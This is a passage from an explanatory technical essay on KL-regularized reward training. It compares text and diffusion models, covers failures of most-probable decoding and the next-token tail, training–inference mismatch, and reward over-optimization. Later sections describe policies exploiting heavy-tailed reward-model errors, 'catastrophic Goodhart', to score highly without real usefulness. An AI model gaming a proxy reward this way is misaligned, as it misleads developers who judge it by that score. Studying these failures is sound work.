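The total KL divergence of an output doesn't depend on the order in which we score its parts. Scoring a text from right to left would change every term in the sum but not the total, and the same is true of an image scored pixel by pixel. Selection also doesn't add more KL divergence when outputs have more parts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the best-of-n bound to a broader class of models, which can include diffusion models according to Beirami and colleagues. Choosing the best of 60,000 images therefore adds at most 10 nats of KL divergence, however many pixels they have.

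Diffusion models also have a chain rule. Each denoising step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell curve. If the fine-tuned and original models use noise of the same size σ but centre it on μ and μ₀, the step has a KL divergence of

|μ − μ₀|² / (2σ²)

If we add these up over the steps and average over the fine-tuned model's runs, we get the KL divergence of the whole denoising path, including every intermediate image. So small differences add up over denoising steps, as they do over tokens.

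But people see only the finished image, and many paths can lead to the same one. The chain rule separates the two parts:

KL(path) = KL(image) + E[KL(path, given the image)]

The second part can't be negative, so the sum over steps is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the image. Suppose two paths lead to the same picture, and the original model takes each half the time while the fine-tuned model always takes the first. The KL divergence between the two models is then 0.69 nats when measured over paths, but zero when measured over pictures. When a language model writes from left to right, the finished text contains every token it chose, so only one path leads to each text and the sum is exact.

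This exactness depends on how the model generates text. A diffusion language model that revises a block of tokens several times can reach the same text by different routes, so a sum over its revisions is again only a bound. Similarly, when an ordinary language model reasons at length before it answers, many chains of reasoning lead to the same answer, so the KL divergence of the answer alone can be much smaller than that of the reasoning and answer together.

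Text varies in length, whereas the number of denoising steps for an image is normally set in advance by the developer. If every image takes 50 steps, the total KL is always 50 times the average per step, so penalizing the total is equivalent to penalizing the average with a different coefficient. A language model's own output determines where a response ends, so reward training can change the response's length as well as its content. The choice between penalizing total KL and average KL per token therefore affects what the policy learns.

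Early choices influence later ones in both image and text generation. Later denoising steps can still change every pixel of an image, but the teacher's first empty reply stays in the transcript and makes another empty reply more likely.

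## Why the likeliest text and the rarest tokens are both unreliable

The KL penalty uses the base model's probability as a measure of how natural a text is. This is mostly reasonable, since a language model gives ordinary sentences far more probability than random strings. But the most probable text is not necessarily the most natural, and tokens with tiny probabilities can still matter. The first problem also occurs with images.

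### Searching for the most probable text

Beam search looks for a high-probability text by extending several partial texts at once. At each step, it adds every possible token to each of them and keeps the most probable results. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. When beam search kept 32 partial texts, the continuation repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When it kept 64 or more, the text ended immediately after the opening.

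The model's probability for the next token jumps up and down in human writing, but it stayed high almost throughout the beam search text. Repetition also reinforces itself, because the model gave a phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. The silent teacher's empty replies became more likely in the same way.

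Beam search can miss the most probable text, so its results can't establish what that text looks like. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched exhaustively for a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8 percent of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. They didn't need to score every possible translation, because each added token multiplies a partial translation's probability by a number below one. Once that probability drops below that of the best complete translation found so far, a program can discard every translation that begins that way.

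BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 with a beam search of width ten to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search had produced good translations partly because it failed to find the most probable ones.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) repeated the exact search on larger models, using 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7 percent of the instructions with LLaMA-7B, a base model, compared with 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Their training examples always contained a full response, which probably explains the drop. But the most probable response could be poor even when it wasn't empty. Alpaca's was sometimes a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the instruction.

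These models are several years old, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) remark in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that newer models fall into repetition less often when a program always picks the most probable next token. But this method doesn't necessarily find the most probable whole text, and there are reasons to expect an exact search for that text to give a bad result even with an excellent model.

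### Typical sets

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the likeliest sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, because heads is likelier on every flip. That sequence has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²²². Any particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails is about 10⁷⁰ times less likely, with a probability of about 10⁻²⁹², but there are about 10²⁹¹ such sequences and only one that is all heads. In practice, nobody will ever see 1,000 heads, and the number of heads will fall between 570 and 630 about 95 percent of the time.

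The typical set contains the sequences x of length T for which

−(1/T) · log p(x) ≈ H

where H is the entropy per flip, here 0.673 nats. The left side is the average surprise per flip. As sequences get longer, nearly all the probability ends up in the typical set. The sequence of 1,000 heads has an average surprise of only 0.511 nats, so it lies outside.

Ordinary writing also contains a less likely word every so often. A text that always uses the most likely next word resembles the run of heads. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but the whole is unlike anything a person would write. For this reason, the method called locally typical sampling sometimes discards the most probable next word.

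A small amount of junk in the training data can also make junk a model's most likely output. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. In their example, a fraction f of the training examples contain one of ten junk texts instead, and a model learns this distribution perfectly. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − f)/2¹⁰⁰, while each junk text has a probability of f/10, so a junk text is the most likely output once f exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If there are only 20 good outputs, as with the translation of a short sentence, f must exceed one third.

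This argument fits the pattern of empty responses. When LLaMA's most likely response was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. In translation, the most likely output was empty more often for longer source sentences, even though the probability of an empty translation went down. The probability of each good translation fell faster, because the number of good translations grows very quickly with length. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most likely translation of a fixed length, the results were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence. They could only search up to 12 tokens, so this is weaker evidence about long texts.

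Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the empty translations on a serious failure of the model. Yoshida and colleagues show that empty translations can be the likeliest even without such a failure, but they don't rule out that one occurred. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, the likeliest remaining ones were still often too short. A bias toward short texts can explain this more easily than a few junk texts can, because every extra token lowers a text's probability.

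The opposite kind of noise harms sampling but doesn't affect the most likely text. Suppose a model has learned from 100-word stories in which one word in ten is misspelled. A sampled story contains ten misspellings on average, and about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives the chance of having none as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The most likely story has no misspellings, since each word is more likely to be spelled right than wrong.

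The KL penalty used in reward training includes the term E[log π(x)], which penalizes a policy for concentrating on a few responses, so the penalty doesn't push the policy toward the base model's most likely text. If a developer left out that term and just added the base model's log probability, log π₀(x), to the reward, the best policy would always write the single text with the highest combined score. With a weak reward, that text could easily be empty or repetitive.

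### The most probable images

Static is an image version of the coin example. If each of an image's 150,528 values is drawn from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the density is highest at a uniformly grey image. But the draws lie about √150,528, or 388, standard deviations from that image, and none of them looks grey.

Models of photographs behave similarly. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for images to which a diffusion model gives unusually high density. The densest images were blurry and had much less detail than the model's ordinary samples. At some settings the search produced unnatural cartoons, which also had higher density than ordinary samples, although the training data contained no cartoons. Images that compress to smaller JPEG files, such as blurry photographs and flat drawings, tended to get higher density estimates.

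*Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports a related failure in DenseFlow, a model that computes exact likelihoods. DenseFlow gave very high likelihoods to sketches and other kinds of images that were rare in its training data. It also gave higher likelihoods to rare-looking generated images than to highly photorealistic ones.

So text and images have the same basic problem here. A blurry face and an endlessly repeated phrase are both simple outputs that lack the improbable details of ordinary data. But images have a fixed size, so an image model has no counterpart to the empty response. The "most probable image" is also less well defined than the most probable text. Probability density depends on the scale of measurement, so storing brightness on a different scale could change which image has the highest density, while renumbering the tokens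 doesn't change a text's probability.

People who optimize images rarely run into this problem because they usually sample, as Grace's defenders pointed out. Most language models also sample, which exposes them to problems with the rarest tokens.

### The next-token tail

At each position, a language model assigns some probability to every token in its vocabulary. Most of the probability usually goes to between a handful and about a thousand tokens, and the rest is spread over tens of thousands of others, called the next-token tail. Each token in the tail is extremely unlikely, but their probabilities add up. If 40,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in 40 million, the model writes one of them 0.1 percent of the time.

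That rate applies at every step. If the chance of a bad token is 0.1 percent at each position, the chance of at least one bad token in 1,000 positions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of making a mistake at each token, independent of the other tokens, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 percent in a response of 100 tokens and almost 100 percent in a response of 10,000. A model can therefore look nearly perfect when judged one token at a time and still make a mistake in most long responses.

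Models tend to give the tail of unlikely tokens too much probability, because training penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The loss is very large when a token appears after the model gave it a probability near zero, but spreading a little probability over thousands of tokens that never appear barely increases the loss.

A bad token can also spoil the text after it. In imitation training, the model predicts the next token after text that people wrote. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, point out that even if these predictions are accurate, they can be quite wrong after text that people wouldn't have written. An odd token creates such text, so the next prediction is less reliable and another odd token becomes more likely. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 Large without restriction, its text soon became incoherent, and the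 model assigned the tokens in this text lower probabilities, on average, than those in human writing.

A response has a 63 percent chance of containing a bad token, but it is less likely to be ruined, because a model may continue sensibly after a strange word, and a model that reasons at length may correct the mistake later. It still can't delete the token. A diffusion model can fix an early error while it is generating an image, and a single wrong pixel in the finished picture is barely visible.

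### Truncated sampling

The standard remedy is to stop drawing tokens from the tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. But a fixed k doesn't suit every position. Hundreds of nouns are reasonable after "She opened the", while almost the only reasonable word after "the United States of" is "America". A small k makes the text bland in the first case, and a large k lets in unsuitable words in the second.

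Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, varies the number of tokens it keeps at each position. It keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen level p. Suppose the most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, and p is 0.9. The first two total only 0.80, so the program keeps all three, discards the rest, and rescales the three to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. Holtzman and colleagues compared sampling methods on 5,000 passages from GPT-2 Large. Text from nucleus sampling was about as predictable to the model as human text, and the method did best in an evaluation combining human ratings of quality with a measure of variety.

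Finlayson and colleagues prove that a threshold can remove every impossible token, meaning every token that would never come next in real text. Let p*ᵢ be the true probability of token i and p̂ᵢ the model's. Assume that the model never underestimates a probability by more than a factor of exp(−δ), so that p̂ⱼ ≥ exp(−δ) · p*ⱼ for every token j. Now add this up over all tokens except i. Because probabilities sum to one,

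1 − p̂ᵢ ≥ exp(−δ) · (1 − p*ᵢ)

If token i is impossible, p*ᵢ = 0 and the inequality becomes p̂ᵢ ≤ 1 − exp(−δ). The model can't underestimate the other tokens' total probability by much, so little is left for an impossible one. A program that keeps only tokens with p̂ᵢ > 1 − exp(−δ) therefore never writes an impossible token.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. If the model underestimates some token by half, the threshold has to be 50 percent, which leaves at most one token to choose from. A threshold of 0.1 percent is safe only if no underestimate exceeds 0.1 percent. Real models surely make larger errors, so the theorem explains why a threshold helps but doesn't justify the low thresholds people use. Any threshold also removes some good tokens, and it can't keep a good token while discarding a bad one to which the model gives a higher probability.

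Finlayson and colleagues try to separate such tokens using one known cause of the errors, the softmax bottleneck. The model's last layer computes tens of thousands of token scores from an internal representation with far fewer numbers, so the model can't produce many of the possible probability distributions. If training has found the best distribution the model can produce, then Wᵀp̂ = Wᵀp*, where W is the last layer's weight matrix, p̂ is the model's distribution and p* is the true one. Otherwise, a small change to the internal representation would reduce the loss. A program can therefore check whether any distribution satisfies this equation in place of p* while giving token i a probability of zero. If none does, token i must be possible, even if the model gives it a very low probability. In small trials, combining this test with a threshold produced better text than a threshold alone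 at settings where the program nearly always picks one of the top few tokens.

### Under-trained tokens

Some tokens are unreliable at every position. Developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string common in the first collection gets its own token, but if it rarely appears in the second, the model learns almost nothing about that token. The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username with its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2023, people found that some GPT-3 models couldn't repeat it when asked and wrote an unrelated word instead.

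Training only lowers an unused token's score. Each time another token comes next, the update lowers the score in proportion to the unused token's current probability. The token soon becomes very unlikely, and the updates shrink to almost nothing. Its weights therefore reflect only that it didn't occur, not what it means. If the model has separate input embeddings, the token's input embedding receives no information from the data and keeps its random starting direction. A reward model built on the same vocabulary can have the same gaps, so its score for a text containing the token may be close to arbitrary.

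No single pixel value is comparable to a rare token. If a red value of 141 never occurred in the training images, an image network would still multiply it by the same weights as 140 and 142, so its response would fall between its responses to those two. Each token has its own embedding, so a language model can't fill in a missing meaning from neighbouring numbers. But an image generator that builds pictures from a fixed list of codes can have the same problem if it rarely uses some of them in training.

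### Two programs with the same weights

Reward training uses the probabilities of sampled tokens to calculate each update. Developers usually generate the responses with an inference engine built for speed and compute the policy gradient with a separate training program. Both programs use the same weights, but they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this the training–inference mismatch.

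One cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The two programs add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the inference engine often stores some of those numbers less precisely.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) offers the clearest evidence that a mismatch between the inference engine's probabilities and the training program's can ruin training on its own. The researchers compared vLLM, a widely used inference engine, with VeXact, an engine they wrote to match the training program's probabilities to the last bit. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with REINFORCE, using each batch of responses for a single update. With vLLM,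 the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, both kept improving, the reward to 0.753 and the AIME score to 0.534.

The average difference in log-probability between the two programs was small, but a few tokens differed by about 1.0, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability. In one response from Qwen3-8B, even the most probable token differed. After "The problem states", the inference engine ranked "that" first, while the training program ranked a colon and a line break first and gave them a probability of 56 percent.

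### Rounding errors and rare tokens

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, trace the instability to the next-token tail. Their argument starts from the scores, or logits, that the model gives to the tokens before turning them into probabilities. If zₐ is the score of token a, then

log pₐ = zₐ − log Σ exp(zₖ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising zₐ by a small amount raises log pₐ by 1 − pₐ times that amount. Raising the score of another token k lowers log pₐ by pₖ times the amount. Suppose the inference engine's scores differ from the training program's by errors εₖ, none larger than ε in either direction. To a close approximation, the difference in log pₐ is

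(1 − pₐ) · εₐ − Σ pₖ · εₖ

with the sum now over all tokens except a. In the worst case, token a's score is too high by ε and every other score is too low by ε. The other probabilities add up to 1 − pₐ, so each of the two parts contributes at most ε · (1 − pₐ), and the mismatch in log-probability is at most

2ε · (1 − pₐ)

With ε = 0.01, a token with 99 percent probability can be off by at most 0.0002, while a token with a one-in-a-million probability can be off by almost 0.02.

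The inference engine also tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rare tokens it draws, because it is more likely to draw a rare token when an error has raised that token's probability. Over a long response, these errors therefore add up instead of cancelling out. Li and colleagues calculate that, for independent bell-curve errors with standard deviation σ, the most likely overestimate in log-probability is between σ² and 2σ². With σ = 0.01, the total for 1,000 rare tokens would be at most 0.2, so the bias becomes serious only if the errors are larger.

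Their remedy combines truncated sampling with training. At each position, both programs drop every token whose probability is less than e⁻¹³ (about 2.3 millionths) times the top token's probability, then rescale the rest. Training then optimizes the policy's reward using only the remaining tokens. This changes the objective slightly. If rewards are between 0 and 1, dropping a total probability of one in a million at each position changes the expected reward by at most 0.016 over 16,384 tokens.

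Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B-Base with mathematics problems and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Without correction, the mismatch grew sharply early on and training collapsed. They also tried importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability in the inference engine. A version that capped this ratio didn't remove the mismatch and performed worse than pruning, which kept training stable. Combining pruning with a version of importance sampling that discards extreme ratios gave the best result on AIME 2025, 26.55 percent above the uncorrected run's peak.

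These results show that pruning can help, but not that the extreme tail caused the collapse. By the paper's bound, a token with a probability of 10 percent can be off by 0.018 when ε is 0.01, almost as much as a token with a probability of one in a million. The paper concludes that the tail is a region of unbounded divergence, yet its bound never exceeds 2ε. Pruning also prevents the policy from writing the odd tokens that can derail a response, which could stabilize training even if both programs agreed perfectly. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of reducing disagreement between the programs.

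### Other explanations of the instability

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, replace the bound with an exact formula. Let p be the sampled token's probability in the training program and q its probability in the inference engine. Let d be the difference between the two log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)]. Then

p/q = p + (1 − p) · exp(d)

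If d is 1, the ratio is 2.70 for a token with a probability of 1 percent but only 1.02 for a token at 99 percent. Because of the factor 1 − p, the same disagreement changes the ratio much more for unlikely tokens than for confident ones. In a large sample of tokens, the typical size of d changed by less than a factor of two while 1 − p varied a millionfold. This suggests that low-probability tokens have much the same errors as other tokens. But the measurement can't rule out larger errors among the very rarest tokens, because 1 − p is almost the same for a token at 5 percent and one at one in a million.

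Yu and colleagues instead trace many of the largest errors to the design of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. A rounding error can change which experts the model uses, and therefore everything computed afterwards. In an ordinary model, d stayed close to zero. Their correction limits unusually large values of d at every level of confidence and doesn't discard rare tokens. It gave each of three mixture-of-experts models its highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks. Changes in which experts are used can't be the whole explanation, though, because training also collapsed for Qwen3-14B, which has no experts.

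*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the pruning paper, argues that the mismatch depends on how training proceeds. When the team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the mismatch and gradient noise grew together, and accuracy collapsed around step 300. Most forms of importance sampling only postponed the collapse. Reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from one millionth to one ten-millionth kept the mismatch low. Smaller updates shouldn't have made the two programs agree better if rounding were only constant noise.

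A permanently low learning rate slows early training, so Zhang and colleagues start with the higher rate and later halve it repeatedly. They base the timing on a sudden increase in response length, from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or 4,000, which came roughly 200 steps before the collapse. This stabilized training for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Part of the growth in mismatch may come from the longer responses, because the measure adds up log-probabilities over the whole response. A response three times as long can have a larger total even if the errors at each token are no worse.

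In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separated the mismatch caused by rounding from the mismatch caused by lag. Lag arises because some systems save time by letting the inference engine keep using old weights while the training program updates its own. Li, Zhou and Lan evaluated each token with the old weights in the training program, which let them split the difference in log-probability exactly into a numerical part and a lag part. The numerical part stayed roughly constant, but the lag part grew because a biased update increases the distance between the old and new weights, which adds bias to the next update.

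Qwen3-0.6B was trained for 40 steps on a number puzzle in two settings. In one, the inference engine stored its weights in only 8 bits, which increases the numerical part of the mismatch. In the other, the inference engine kept the starting weights throughout. The table shows each trained model's KL divergence from a model trained without either mismatch, divided by the KL divergence between two models trained independently without either mismatch. Score centering subtracts the average gradient of log-probability under the inference engine, which removes a systematic push on the weights.

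| Correction | 8-bit engine, divergence | 8-bit engine, accuracy | Old weights, divergence | Old weights, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.50 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.10 | 32.0% |

Training without a mismatch reached 46.5 percent accuracy. Score centering repaired almost all the damage from the 8-bit engine but left most of the damage from old weights. A correction that works in one training system may therefore fail in another, and a successful correction doesn't prove that the damage had a single cause. The numerical part stayed constant in these runs, but that doesn't directly contradict *Beyond Precision*, because the runs lasted only 40 steps and the collapse in that paper came after about 300.

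Together, these papers make a strong case that small differences in probability can destabilize reward training, but a much weaker case that the rarest tokens are the main cause. The disagreement after "The problem states" involved two of the most probable tokens at that position, so pruning the rarest tokens would not have removed it.

Image models round their numbers too. If a developer trains a diffusion model by policy gradient, two programs can calculate slightly different centres for the bell curve at a denoising step, and so different probabilities for the same image. A pathwise gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't use the probability of the output. A rounding error then shifts the image by an invisible amount and usually changes the slope of the reward very little. Language models are more vulnerable to rounding errors partly because they have no derivative through their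 tokens and so have to learn from the probabilities of their outputs.

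## What happens as the reward is pushed higher

### One rare response with a high reward

Developers can push a policy toward higher reward by training it longer or by lowering β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Suppose a base model can give three responses to a prompt: an ordinary one with a reward of 0, a better one with a reward of 1, and a strange one with a reward of 10. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results so they sum to one.

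| Response | Reward | Base model | Optimum at β = 2 | Optimum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 83.4% | 26.7% |
| Better | 1 | 9.99% | 15.3% | 8.0% |
| Strange | 10 | 0.01% | 1.4% | 65.3% |

Halving β raises the strange response's multiplier from e⁵ (about 148) to e¹⁰ (about 22,000), so the response goes from rare to usual. The KL divergence from the base model rises from 0.07 to 5.4 nats.

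Whether this is good depends on whether the reward of 10 is correct. If it is, average utility rises from 0.10 under the base model to 0.29 at β = 2 and 6.61 at β = 1. If the strange response is actually worthless and the other two rewards are correct, average utility rises to 0.15 at β = 2 but falls to 0.08 at β = 1, below the base model's 0.10. The average proxy reward is the same in both cases, so a developer who watches only that number can't tell which case applies.

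### Heavy-tailed errors

A real model can produce a vast number of responses, so it matters how often the reward model makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

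A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t eventually stays above e^(−at) for every positive a. For example, a reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ is heavy-tailed. Bell curves and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

The main theorem says that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the base model and have a finite average, some policy reaches any average reward you choose while staying within any KL limit above zero. To build such a policy, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. These responses add at least (c/t) · t = c to the average reward. The KL divergence is approximately

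(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / Pr(U > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so as t rises, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero while the gain stays at c.

Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base model, and c is 10. At t = 1,000, one in 100 of the policy's responses has a reward above the threshold, compared with one in a billion of the base model's, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, one in 100,000 of the policy's responses does, and the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. In both cases, the average reward rises by more than 10. Raising the average by 10 would take at least 7.6 nats if the rewards followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and at least 50 nats if they followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

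A companion theorem shows that if utility is light-tailed under the base model, a tiny KL divergence can change average utility only slightly. So when errors are heavy-tailed and utility isn't, some policies get enormous rewards with almost no KL divergence from the base model but are no more useful than it is. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The formula for the optimum also fails here, because its constant Z, the base model's average of exp(U/β), is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward. No value of β therefore gives a best policy. A model with a maximum response length does have finitely many responses, and so a highest reward, but the theorem is still a good guide if that reward is large enough.

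The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together during training, which could allow utility to grow too.

### Light-tailed errors

The outlook is much better if utility and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Average utility then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that utility itself has no upper limit. The reason is that exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the optimum improves utility exactly as much as if the reward contained no error. The error only wastes KL divergence. (The theorem needs tails somewhat lighter than exponential, because with an exponential tail Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

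Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast when they replaced the KL penalty with a cutoff that keeps only responses scoring above t. With heavy-tailed errors, nearly every response above a high cutoff scores that high because of a huge error, so average utility falls back to the base model's level. They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. In most of these simulations, the errors were half as spread out as utility. Utility rose steadily when the errors followed a bell curve. In five of six simulations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first and then began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 draws. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never improved utility noticeably.

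Independence matters as much as the tails. Suppose utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad responses, but for those with utility between −1 and 1 it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. Yet a response with a very high score is almost certainly a mediocre one with a lucky error, because a response that deserves the score is far rarer. As the cutoff rises, average utility approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses, those near 1 need the smallest errors and so dominate.)

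### Long texts and images

Kwa and colleagues define KL divergence over a sequence as an average over the tokens, but their result doesn't depend on this choice. They first construct a distribution over whole responses whose total KL divergence is tiny, and the average per token can't exceed the total. A policy can always reproduce such a distribution by assigning each token the right probability given the text before it. Penalizing the total would therefore not protect against heavy-tailed errors either.

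The main theorem depends only on the distribution of rewards, not on whether the output is made of tokens or pixels, so it applies equally to an image generator. With a diffusion model, we can reweight whole denoising paths according to the reward of the finished image. The KL divergence of the paths then equals that of the images, and both can be as small as we like. If text is more vulnerable than images in this respect, it must be because the reward models for text make larger errors.

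### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous and included one outlier. Llama's texts are the better test because no developer would use a random token generator as a base model.

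A sample of 16,000 texts says little about responses rarer than one in 16,000. The team therefore also searched for high-scoring sequences, using gradients to suggest token replacements and then checking their actual scores. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence of 133 tokens had a reward of 2.2377 and a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama. Suppose a policy writes this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise copies Llama. Its KL divergence is

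0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

and its average reward rises by

0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026

because Llama's own average reward is −0.3329. (The paper prints the base reward without its minus sign, which would make the gain 0.019, but its stated total of 0.0257 fits only the negative value.) For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could instead sample from the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which would raise the reward far more.

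This favours light tails because a catastrophic policy needs responses whose rewards are enormous relative to their improbability, and the sequence the search found gains only about 0.002 points of reward per nat of improbability. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences and may have missed better ones. It ignored probability when looking for high rewards, so it was unlikely to find ordinary-looking text with a score that was far too high. Both reward models are also small and several years old. In principle, a light-tailed reward could also result from heavy-tailed errors and equally extreme utilities cancelling out, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

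### Bounded and pass-or-fail rewards

Catastrophic Goodhart is impossible if every reward lies between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the average reward can rise by at most √(KL/2), so a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can gain at most 0.1. The limit has to apply to the reward for each response. If a developer caps only the average reward, heavy-tailed errors still let the policy reach the cap with almost no KL divergence.

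Clipping large rewards can create new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit. If the developer clips that reward, the agent gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A limit on rewards also doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimization. In the three-response example, no reward was above 10, but average utility still ended lower than it started.

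Rewards from an automatic checker are usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the base model passes with probability A, the KL-regularized optimum passes with probability

A · exp(1/β) / [A · exp(1/β) + 1 − A]

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, this optimum becomes the base model restricted to passing responses. Suppose 9 percent of a base model's responses are correct, 1 percent are wrong but pass, and 90 percent fail. At β = 0.2, about 94 percent of the optimum's responses pass, and in the limit all of them do. Among passing responses, correct ones still outnumber wrong ones nine to one, because they all have the same reward. Accuracy therefore rises from 9 percent toward 90 percent as β decreases, and never falls along the way. The KL divergence from the base model never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

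Training may not reach this optimum, however. Without a KL penalty, all policies that always pass score equally, including one that gives the same wrong answer every time. With a small penalty, the right policy scores highest, but a network usually can't match it exactly, so it matters how imperfect policies score. Dymetman compares two candidates in a toy problem with three valid answers. One gives a valid answer 93 percent of the time and keeps the base model's mix of valid answers. The other is valid 98 percent of the time but gives the same answer 88 percent of the time. When β is below about 0.064, the repetitive candidate scores higher. This may help explain why reward training on checkable problems often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

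### Over-optimization curves

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true utility of many responses, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. The gold model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The team trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these choices and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

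The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

R = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n

R = d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In the formula for reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so the decline is more gradual.

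These formulas describe the data without explaining it, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reached the same improvement as best-of-n at a much higher KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare methods, since changes to a policy can increase it without affecting either score.

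Random errors alone can't explain the decline. If utility and error are independent bell curves, the expected gain in utility is a fixed share of the gain in proxy reward:

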